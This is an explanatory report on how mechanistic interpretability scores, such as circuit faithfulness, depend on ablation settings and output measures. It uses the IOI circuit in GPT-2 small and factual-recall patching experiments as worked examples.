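# When interpretability scores depend on analysis settings, and how to tell what their size means

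## How interpretability scores are computed and what it means to calibrate one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers claim that certain parts do a particular job and support the claim with a score. One such score is the share of a model's performance on a task that a small set of parts can reproduce alone. Another, "loss recovered", measures how well a model still predicts text after a simplified description replaces the activity of one layer.

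These scores depend on the model, as they should, but also on how the analyst measures it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the details of this common method and found that their choices changed which parts of the same model appeared important. They call such choices hyperparameters. A plainer word is settings, meaning any choices the analyst makes that are not part of the model under study.

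### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

The language models in this literature are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from these streams and adds to them. An attention head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, weights some more than others, and adds the result to the current one. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. The output of a head or an MLP on a given input is called its activation.

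After the last layer, the model converts the final state of the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit's value is meaningful only relative to the other logits.

Differences between logits do have a fixed meaning, and most of the scores below build on them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit difference is the logit of the correct token, here "Mary", minus the logit of a chosen wrong token, here "John". A difference of 0 means the model gives both names the same probability, and a difference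 of 3 means it gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", because e³ is about 20.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this measure partly because each component's addition to the running sum changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whatever the other components have done. The measure also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a part of the model that detects that a name should come next.

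### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a component matters for a prediction, a researcher changes its activation during a run and watches the output. Ablation is the form of this whose purpose is to remove the information that the component carries. The component's output cannot just go missing, since later layers take it as input, so the researcher has to put something in its place. Four replacement values are common:

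- Zeros. This is the simplest choice. Wang and colleagues object that 0 is an arbitrary value: later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, and zeros take that away too. Their own zero ablations gave noisy results.
- A mean. The researcher averages the component's activation over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, a head loses the information about which name it is and keeps the information that it is a name.
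- Noise. The researcher adds random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens, runs the model on the damaged input and uses the activations that result. Zhang and Nanda scale the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token vectors.
- The activation from another input. The researcher runs the model on a second, similar prompt and copies the activation across. This is activation patching, also known as resample ablation.

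Activation patching takes three runs. In the version Zhang and Nanda describe, the researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which has a different answer. The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the model answers "Paris" again, that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest.

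The same experiment can be run in the other direction, by patching corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results, and they illustrate this with a small logical example. Suppose component C produces the right output only if both A and B carry the right signal. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run changes nothing, because B is still wrong. Corrupting A alone in the clean run destroys the behaviour. A therefore gets no importance in one direction and the maximum in the other, even without noise or error. If C requires only one of the two signals, the results swap.

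### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections (edges) between them, that a researcher claims is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test this claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues computed it by subtracting the circuit's average logit difference from the full model's. They also expressed the result as a percentage, reporting that their circuit for the Mary-and-John task reached 87% of the model's performance.

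"Ablate everything outside the circuit" leaves a lot open. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six decisions behind an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to touch
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
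- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They listed the six choices made in each of seven earlier works, and no two works matched on all six. The output measure is a further choice.

Researchers also disagree about what a faithful circuit should contain. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that "faithful" can refer to two goals. The first is to find the components that help the model do the task, and the second is to find every component that affects the task, including those that push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves out the opposing components can outperform the full model, which is a success under the first goal but an error under the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore use a separate measure for each goal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a research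 competition, uses both measures.

Faithfulness scores can exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m, and 0.07, or 7%, for another in a Gemma model.

### The normalised score and its zero point

Most of these scores fit one formula:

s = (v − b) / (t − b)

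Here v is the measured result, such as the logit difference when the circuit runs alone. The zero point b is the result that counts as 0%, and the full point t is the result that counts as 100%, normally the intact model's result.

Take a circuit with a logit difference of 2.6 in a model whose own logit difference is 3. The score then depends on b:

| Zero point b | How it could arise | Range t − b | Score |
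|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The analyst divides by the full model's result and subtracts nothing | 3 | 87% |
| 2 | The model still favours the right token after full ablation | 1 | 60% |
| −3 | The corrupted prompt makes the model favour the wrong token just as strongly | 6 | 93% |

The circuit and its shortfall of 0.4 are the same in all three rows. The scores differ because the zero point, b, changes what the shortfall is divided by. This is easier to see if the formula is rewritten as 1 − s = (t − v) / (t − b), where t − v is the shortfall. As b rises toward t, the same shortfall lowers the score more. The score turns negative once b exceeds v, and at b = 2.9 it is −300%.

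Rankings are more reliable than the sizes of scores. With b and t fixed, and b below t, a circuit at 2.8 ranks above a circuit at 2.6 wherever the zero point lies. The order isn't guaranteed across tasks or models, because each task and model has its own b and t. Changing the replacement value can reorder circuits even on a single task, because it changes v as well as b.

Published work sets the zero point in several ways. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) mean-ablate the whole model. They argue that this gives the model's "prior" performance, which is what it can do with information about the task but not about the particular input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same zero point. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also ablates everything, but replaces the activations with those from a second prompt that has a different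 answer. The model should then give the second prompt's answer, which puts b well below 0. The same percentage would therefore represent a different shortfall under each method.

Sometimes the zero point does not match the test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of MLP neurons by mean-ablating the other neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving the attention heads and all earlier layers intact. But its zero point comes from a model with every head and every MLP neuron ablated. A circuit with no neurons would still keep the heads and the early layers, so it could score well above 0%. A separate problem is that the paper's underlying measure divides the correct token's logit by the largest logit. Adding a constant to every logit changes this ratio but not the model's predictions.

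### What calibration means here

In this report, calibrating an interpretability score means comparing it with known reference points and knowing its spread. This is a working definition, not an established term of the field. It resembles calibrating a thermometer, where the maker marks the levels reached in melting ice and boiling water so that later readings have a meaning, and repeated readings show how far to trust them. It differs from the calibration of predicted probabilities, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A faithfulness score of 87% can't be checked that way because there is no later event to compare it with.

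Mueller and colleagues chose the formula because it supplies two reference points. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance relative to full ablation, and 1 means that it matches the model. These two points are often not enough, because they don't show what a worthless circuit of the same size would score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds such a point by comparing each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of equal size. All 75 reach the 100th percentile, which rules out the possibility that any set of edges would have done as well. But a percentile shows only rank. A circuit that scores 87% would rank above the random sets whether they scored 5% or 80%, though its score would be much more impressive in the first case. The paper also reports z-scores, which measure the distance from the random sets in units of their spread.

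The best possible score may be unknown, which leaves the scale without a reference point at the top. Mueller and colleagues use two measures that summarise faithfulness across many circuit sizes, but they concede that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate for a realistic network. They therefore trained a model that implements a known circuit, so that they could check directly which edges a method had got right.

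The other half of the definition is the score's spread. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists stability as a separate dimension of evaluation, meaning whether a finding holds up under other random seeds, other hyperparameters and paraphrased inputs. But a small spread doesn't guarantee that a score is correct. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) kept the circuits, prompts and interventions fixed and changed only the output measure. All three measures it tried put some pairs of circuits in the wrong order, judged by the circuits' behaviour on held-out data, so in some of those cases the measures could agree and still be wrong.

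### Three reasons why a score moves

Scores can change under a new setting for three different reasons, so a change alone is often not enough to conclude that the original number was an artifact.

The new setting may have changed what the score measures. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the Mary-and-John task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should ablate with zeros. A researcher who assumes that a name comes next, and wants to know how the model picks the right one, should ablate with means. In a LessWrong post on circuit metrics, Niels and Iván describe an extreme case in which part of the model has the same non-zero output on every prompt of the task. Zeroing out that part is likely to give the remaining circuit a very bad faithfulness score. Replacing it with its activation from another prompt changes nothing, so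 the score is very good. Both scores are correct, because zeroing tests whether the model requires the constant, while replacement tests whether the constant distinguishes one prompt from another.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects what patching locates. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching with activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where it handles the language.

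A setting can also be arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the claim under test favours one value over another. Any part of the score that comes from an arbitrary setting is an artifact in the strict sense. One example is the noise level in a noise ablation. A claim about where a model stores a fact gives no reason to use three standard deviations rather than two, yet Heimersheim and Nanda warn that at a slightly lower noise level the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. Another example is the order of averaging and dividing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* averages over prompts and then divides, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* divides prompt by prompt and then averages, and both call the result faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this kind of choice explicit by writing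 eight faithfulness measures as versions of one general formula, in which the aggregation method is a separate component.

An analyst can sometimes average over an arbitrary setting. For example, circuit size usually depends on a cut-off that the researcher picks. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and report the area under the resulting curve, so that no single cut-off determines which method scores best.

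Finally, a score may contain sampling noise. *Same Task, Different Circuits* pairs each prompt with a randomly chosen second prompt, so a rerun with new pairs would give a slightly different score even with the same settings. This noise shrinks as the sample grows. If the scores of single prompts have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, their mean has a standard error of 5 points over 100 independent prompts and half a point over 10,000. A larger sample does not remove differences that come from an arbitrary setting or from asking a different question.

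Whether changing a setting changes the question or is merely an arbitrary choice depends on how precisely the researcher has stated the claim. If a paper claims only to have found "the circuit for indirect objects", the choice between mean ablation and zero ablation is arbitrary, because the claim favours neither. If the paper claims to have found the parts that select the right name once the model is set to produce a name, mean ablation is the appropriate choice, and a low score under zero ablation does not count against the claim.

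## The 87 per cent faithfulness score of the indirect object identification circuit

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues published their circuit for it in 2022. Miller and colleagues describe this circuit as the most studied in any language model. In 2024, they recomputed its 87% score under other settings without changing the circuit, and some of the new scores were well above 100%.

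### The task and the circuit

Each prompt introduces two people, mentions one of them again, and stops just before the other's name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. If A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, the names appear in the order A, B, B and the correct next name is A, so this is an ABBA prompt. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store") makes it a BABA prompt with the same answer.

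Wang and colleagues generated both kinds from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names. They also used the templates to make ABC prompts, which have three different names, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar but no single right answer, because no name is repeated.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. On IOI prompts its average logit difference is 3.56, and it prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues claim that it finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit has 26 heads:

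- Three duplicate token heads, four induction heads and two previous token heads detect that John has come up before, and where.
- Four S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the prompt and steer later heads away from John.
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads do the reverse, and lower the logit of the name they attend to.
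- Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying if a researcher ablates the name movers.

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's activation only along chosen routes to a later component.

Some of their evidence for the mechanism involves no ablation. If the model works by discarding a repeated name, then repeating Mary as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead, as a control, lowered the rate to 0.4%.

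### How Wang and colleagues obtained 87%

The faithfulness test runs the model on IOI prompts with most of its heads disabled:

1. Keep the 26 heads, each only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. These pairs of head and position are 1.1% of all such pairs in the model.
2. Replace the output of every other pair with its mean over ABC prompts. Take the mean within one template at a time, so that each position keeps its grammatical role.
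3. Leave all the MLPs, the embeddings and the normalisation steps running.
4. Average the logit difference over the prompts.

The full model's logit difference is 3.56, and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, at 3.10. The faithfulness score is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. The calculation does not subtract a fully ablated model's logit difference, so a score of 0% corresponds to a logit difference of 0.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Knocking out a single MLP usually does little harm, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1 and the model favoured the wrong name. The 87% is the score of 26 heads together with all the MLPs, so it supports a claim about which heads the task needs but is little evidence about the rest of the model.

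Other figures in the same paper show that the score only loosely tracks the quality of the description. A "naive" circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the early heads has a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the gap for the circuit that Wang and colleagues prefer is 0.46. Removing only the two negative heads from the preferred circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the model's, even though the circuit then omits part of what the model does.

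### The same circuit under other settings

Miller and colleagues kept the logit difference as the measure and varied the way of isolating the circuit. They also varied the prompts.

| Change from the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit, instead of heads | Substantially higher; the median is well over 100% at the specified token positions |
| Use activations from single ABC prompts, instead of means | Lower; the difference is significant for heads (p = 0.00001) but not for edges |
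| Ablate at all token positions, instead of the specified ones | Consistently lower |
| Compute the mean over more ABC prompts | Rises steadily with the number of prompts |
| Score the two name orders separately | BABA prompts score systematically higher than ABBA prompts |

An analyst can test the circuit by ablating whole heads or by ablating edges. Both tests remove the influence of heads outside the circuit, but they treat the heads inside it differently. When the analyst ablates whole heads, any two surviving heads can still communicate, including over connections that the published diagram leaves out. For instance, the early previous token heads can still pass information directly to the name movers. Ablating edges also cuts the connections missing from the diagram.

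Removing more of the model raises the average score to nearly 150%, although one would expect it to lower the score. The removed connections must therefore, on balance, reduce the logit difference in the intact model. Connections to and from the negative heads are an obvious candidate, given the jump to 4.07 above, but that is a guess.

A score of 150% also matches the model less closely than a score of 87%. At 150%, the circuit's logit difference is about 5.3, while the model's is 3.56. This error is nearly four times the original error of 0.46. Miller and colleagues find this result concerning because edges at specified positions come closest to the hypothesis Wang and colleagues proposed.

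An activation can be replaced with its mean over ABC prompts or with its value on a single ABC prompt. Both replacements keep the information that a name comes next. The mean averages over the particular names, and may be a vector that no real prompt would produce. The activation from a single prompt is realistic, but it contains information about that prompt's names. Later layers aren't linear, so their response to an average input can differ from the average of their responses to the separate inputs.

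The score depends on the number of ABC prompts used to compute the mean. The original mean used about seven per template, so it probably still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. With more prompts, these traces cancel out and the score goes up, so the 87% was somewhat too low by the paper's own method.

The original 87% score averages over ABBA and BABA prompts, which differ in the order of the first two names. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention, and that the position signal has more than twice the effect. Swapping the first two names changes that position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found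 that GPT-2's circuits depend heavily on name order. Their method uses no patching or corrupted prompts, so the choice of replacement value can't have produced this result. The result suggests that the 87% score averages over two somewhat different mechanisms, though it doesn't explain why BABA prompts score higher.

Miller and colleagues also report that the score varies widely between individual prompts, and that it is higher if the analyst computes a percentage for each prompt and then averages the percentages.

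### The docstring and sports-player circuits

The same tests gave equally unstable results for two other published circuits. One, which Heimersheim and Janiak found in a four-layer model without MLPs, names the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. When they ablated whole heads using activations from other prompts and ignored token positions, the circuit got 58% of prompts right, against 56% for the full model.

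When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score depended heavily on the replacement value, and mean activations gave much better scores than activations from other prompts. On another circuit, taking the specified token positions into account lowered the scores sharply, which suggests that the circuit's heads contribute substantially at positions missing from the description. On the IOI circuit, ignoring the positions lowered the score. The direction of an effect on one circuit therefore doesn't reliably predict its direction on another.

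The sports-player circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing every activation with its mean puts the zero point at about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing among the three sports. Replacing them with activations from a corrupted prompt puts it at 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model gives that sport.

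The circuit's own accuracy also drops to 0% under the second method. Miller and colleagues don't fault the original researchers, who were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to have found a complete circuit.

### A compiled model with a known circuit

These comparisons cannot show which score is right, because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Because researchers know the program, they also know what every connection is for.

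At each position, the X-Proportion program outputs the fraction of the characters so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. An MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head in the second layer receives these marks and averages them over all positions up to the current one. The head also has a direct edge from the input, but it uses only the positional encoding from that edge, which is the part of a token's vector that gives its place in the sequence.

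Does the direct edge belong to the circuit? Consider the fourth position, where the head should average 0, 1, 0 and 1.

- Under resampling, the edge carries activations from another input, say z, w, w, y, x. The letter at the fourth position is now y, but the head ignores letters on this edge. The positional encoding still indicates the fourth position, so the output is still 1/2. The edge can go without any loss, and a minimal circuit leaves it out.
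- Under zero ablation, the positional encoding disappears as well. The head can no longer tell which marks to average and the output goes wrong, so the circuit has to include the edge.

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues used this model, and a second one that reverses a sequence, to test three automatic methods of circuit discovery. Their reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but the three methods searched with resampling or an approximation to it. Two of the methods also ablated whole components rather than edges. None of the three fully recovered the reference circuit.

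Miller and colleagues made two of the three methods work on edges, as the third, ACDC, already did, and used resampling to redefine the reference circuit. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly on both models. ACDC's result changed only because of the new reference circuit. The methods had appeared weak because two ablation settings did not match.

### Which choices the claim settles

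Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts determines a best circuit only when the analyst also specifies the ablation and the output measure, because the ablation partly defines the task. The X-Proportion model supports this. "The circuit that computes the proportion" could mean every connection the computation needs, which zero ablation finds, or every connection whose content varies between inputs, which resampling finds.

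A precise enough claim determines this choice in advance. How many of the six choices involved in an ablation did the IOI claim determine?

| Choice | Setting used for the 87% | Does the claim settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Attention heads, with MLPs left alone | Yes; the claim is about heads |
| Heads, edges or paths | Heads | Only once the researcher says whether the claim covers the connections |
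| Replacement value | Mean over ABC prompts | In part; it rules out zeros |
| Token positions | Those specified in the circuit | Yes; the circuit consists of heads at particular positions |
| Destroy or restore the clean signal | Destroy | Yes, if the claim is that the circuit suffices alone |
| Ablate the circuit or everything else | Everything else | Yes, for the same reason |

The last two rows go together. To show that the circuit is enough by itself, the analyst has to use a normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a run on a corrupted prompt does not show this, because the restored signal can also leave the circuit and reach the output through the rest of the model, as Miller and colleagues point out.

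The choice between ablating heads and ablating edges arises because the claim is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues say that 26 heads account for most of the behaviour, and they also publish a diagram of how those heads are connected. Ablating heads tests the first statement and gives 87%. Testing the diagram requires ablating edges, which gives a median well over 100%. These results are consistent because the heads recover most of the behaviour, and the diagram leaves out connections that reduce it.

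The remaining choice is the replacement value. The claim presupposes that the next word should be a name, which rules out zeros and a mean over ordinary web text, where most positions don't call for a name. The description "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also gives the reference prompts. A mean over ABC prompts and an activation from a single ABC prompt are both suitable, and the claim gives no reason to prefer either.

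Few works argue for either mean ablation or patching over the other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation because it led to much more complete circuits, while patching made good scores easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits. That is a reason to choose the stricter test, but it doesn't make the patching score wrong.

The size of the reference set and the order of the names are not among the six choices, and the claim makes it fairly clear how to handle both. The reference set was a small sample, and adding prompts brings the estimate closer to the intended mean. The claim covers both name orders, so a researcher can report a score for each. The choice between means and single prompts is the clearest case of an arbitrary setting in the re-evaluation, and it makes a significant difference for the IOI heads.

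### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness alone is not enough. If a model contains two identical circuits and either one can do the task, one of them alone is perfectly faithful but is only half the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria.

A circuit C is complete if it keeps behaving like the full model M when we remove the same components from both. For any set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score is |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, where F is the average logit difference and ∖ means "without". If C is one of the two identical circuits in the example and K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still has the other copy, so the score is large.

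There are too many possible sets K to test them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the scores were small. A greedy search for the worst case found sets with scores of up to 3.09. That also happens to be 87% of the original logit difference, but here a high percentage is a bad result. The naive circuit did about as badly in this search.

Minimality requires that for every component v there is a set K of other components such that, once K is removed, also removing v changes the result noticeably. Every head passes with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, some only barely. For two of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues first had to remove all the name movers and negative heads, which left a logit difference of 0.45. Also removing either backup head lowered it to 0.41.

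Niels and Iván argue that these formulas don't always capture the ideas behind them. In one of their toy models, component A does the whole task. Two further components always output −1 and +1, and the model adds up all three outputs. Under zero ablation:

- The circuit with all three components is faithful, complete and minimal. It counts as minimal because removing only the −1 or only the +1 ruins the sum.
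- Component A by itself is also faithful, complete and minimal, so the criteria can't choose between a circuit and another one three times its size.
- The circuit made of A and the −1 is incomplete. Taking the −1 out makes it complete, which is odd for a measure that should detect missing parts.
- If the analyst treats the −1 and the +1 as one component, its output is always 0. Removing it changes nothing, and the full circuit is no longer minimal.

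Completeness also partly measures faithfulness. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is the gap between the circuit and the model, so an unfaithful circuit also counts as incomplete. A complete circuit must also contain every backup component, and Niels and Iván note that one can argue for or against this requirement.

These results also depend on the replacement value. Resampling either constant component would have no effect, so neither would count as necessary. Measuring completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the ablation.

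Later papers often use a simpler test of completeness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* takes from Marks and colleagues. The researcher ablates the circuit and checks whether the model does as badly as one with everything ablated. On the normalised scale, a perfect circuit scores 0 for completeness. This test needs one ablation instead of a search over subsets, and it still detects the problem in the example of the two identical circuits, because the surviving copy would keep the score well above 0. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) instead compared six circuits with random circuits. The two synthetic circuits met its criteria, while the four that researchers had found by hand, including the IOI circuit, met them to varying degrees.

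### What later work has done with the two results

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies how models compensate for ablations, still uses the IOI circuit as a test case because earlier work had already settled which role each head plays. This use relies on the heads' roles and does not require the 87% score to be exact.

Newer models also show the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues reported. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) ablates with activations from corrupted prompts for every method it compares. When its docstring-task circuits were run with mean activations instead, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B dropped to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Means had been the more lenient choice in the 2024 tests, so there is no standard way to convert one kind of score into the other. The paper also states that its edge counts don't imply that a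 circuit would work with everything else set to zero.

The effect of testing edges rather than whole components can also reverse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares a test that keeps only the selected edges with one that keeps every outgoing edge of the selected components. The looser test raises accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, whereas on the IOI circuit the edge-level test gave the higher score. Part of the reason may be that accuracy can't exceed 100%, while a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's.

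Other researchers now repeat their main result with several replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses both zeros and means. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how models learn "off-by-one addition", in which every sum is one too high. Ablating the relevant heads returned the model to ordinary addition on 100% of prompts, whether the replacement was zeros, a mean or a value specific to each prompt.

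In other cases, the settings change the scores but not which method scores higher. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a method for finding backup heads and tests it on IOI in GPT-2 small under four replacement values. It reports the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a true backup head above a head that isn't one. The new method scores between 0.941 and 0.974, and the standard method of ablating one head at a time scores between 0.603 and 0.753. The standard method's score varies by 0.15 across replacement values, but its best score is still far below the new method's worst.

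Repeating a test with a different ablation can also remove a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted separate circuits for rare and common words, and the edges unique to one group seemed to help slightly more on that group's own words. This advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. It also disappeared under zero ablation, but this is weaker evidence because zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance, which left little room for a difference to show.

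The prompts have changed too. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) splits IOI into an ABBA and a BABA dataset, because the same position holds a different name in each and averaging across both datasets would mix the names. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) examines the worst cases as well as the average, and finds a large gap between them for the IOI circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question whether a task has a single circuit. They wrote variants of IOI, for instance with three people instead of two, automatically extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant's prompts, and in the seventh, neither did. Automatic extraction is unstable, so some of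 these failures may come from the method, although Rai and colleagues count a failure only when the drop exceeds the sampling error in the test prompts.

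## Logit difference, probability and KL divergence in activation patching

The tests on the IOI circuit varied the ablation but always used logit difference as the output measure. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda instead compared three measures on the same patching experiments. The choice of measure changed which heads they detected and which part of a prompt seemed to matter most for recalling a fact.

### The three measures

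Each measure scores a patch by how far it moves the output of the corrupted run. Let r be the clean prompt's answer ("Paris") and r′ the corrupted prompt's answer ("Rome"). Write C, X and P for the model's next-token probabilities in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The effect of the patch is then one of the following:

- Probability: P(r) − X(r).
- Logit difference: LD = logit(r) − logit(r′). The effect is the patched LD minus the corrupted LD. Zhang and Nanda divide this by the clean LD minus the corrupted LD, so that 1 means full restoration.
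- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: D(C‖Q) = Σ C(t) · ln(C(t) / Q(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary. It is 0 if Q equals the clean distribution and positive otherwise. The effect is D(C‖X) − D(C‖P), or how much closer the patch brings the whole output to the clean one.

These metrics give different results even with a vocabulary of two tokens, where the probability of r is 1 / (1 + e^(−LD)). The last column below is calculated for a clean run with a logit difference of 6.

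| Logit difference | Probability of r | KL divergence from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.676 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0 |

A patch that raises the logit difference from 0 to 2 has the same effect in logits as one that raises it from 4 to 6. But the first raises probability by 38 percentage points and the second by less than 2. The effects differ even more in KL divergence, at 0.56 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

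KL also treats overshooting differently. If a patch takes the logit difference to 8, the normalised logit difference goes above 100%, while the KL divergence rises again because the output has moved away from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda mention this as the reason Conmy and colleagues proposed KL for circuits that omit negative heads. However, KL also responds to changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability between two irrelevant words.

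### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model recalls a fact in its early and middle MLP layers, while it processes the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda re-examined this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of equal-length prompts. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with the answers Paris and Kyoto.

They produced the corrupted run in two ways, by swapping in the other prompt's subject or by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of all the subject's tokens. Then they restored the clean MLP outputs five adjacent layers at a time, at each token position. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token, and divided by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

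| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Each ratio compares the effects of restoring MLPs at two places in the prompt, under a single measure and a single corruption. It does not give the size of either effect or a share of the model's recall. With swapped subjects, restoring MLPs at the last subject token raised the probability of the right answer 4.33 times as much as restoring them at the middle tokens, but the ratio was only 1.22 in logits. With noise and the logit difference, the ratio was below 1, so restoring MLPs at the middle tokens had the larger effect. Zhang and Nanda saw the same gap between the measures with other window sizes and in the larger model GPT-J.

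The curve in the two-token example probably explains much of the gap. GPT-2 XL's average logit difference on these prompts is 6.85. Each prompt in a pair serves once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one, so the average in the swapped runs must be −6.85. If we start from that value and still assume only two tokens, a patch that adds 3 to the logit difference raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.02, while a patch that adds 6 raises it to 0.30. The larger patch has twice the effect in logits but 15 times the effect in probability. Measuring in probability therefore exaggerates how much the position with the largest effect exceeds the others, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it makes patching plots "overly sharp".

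Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that recall happens mainly at the last subject token could be about logits or probabilities, so we can't use it to decide which column to use.

### Components that lower the right answer

Because a probability can't fall below zero, using it as the metric can hide heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda showed this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patched each head in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

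In the corrupted runs the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could score below −0.03 on average. The cut-off for a negative head was −0.027, so a head had to push the average probability below 0.003 to be detected. One of the two negative name mover heads scored −0.022 and went undetected with probability, though it was detected with both logit difference and KL divergence.

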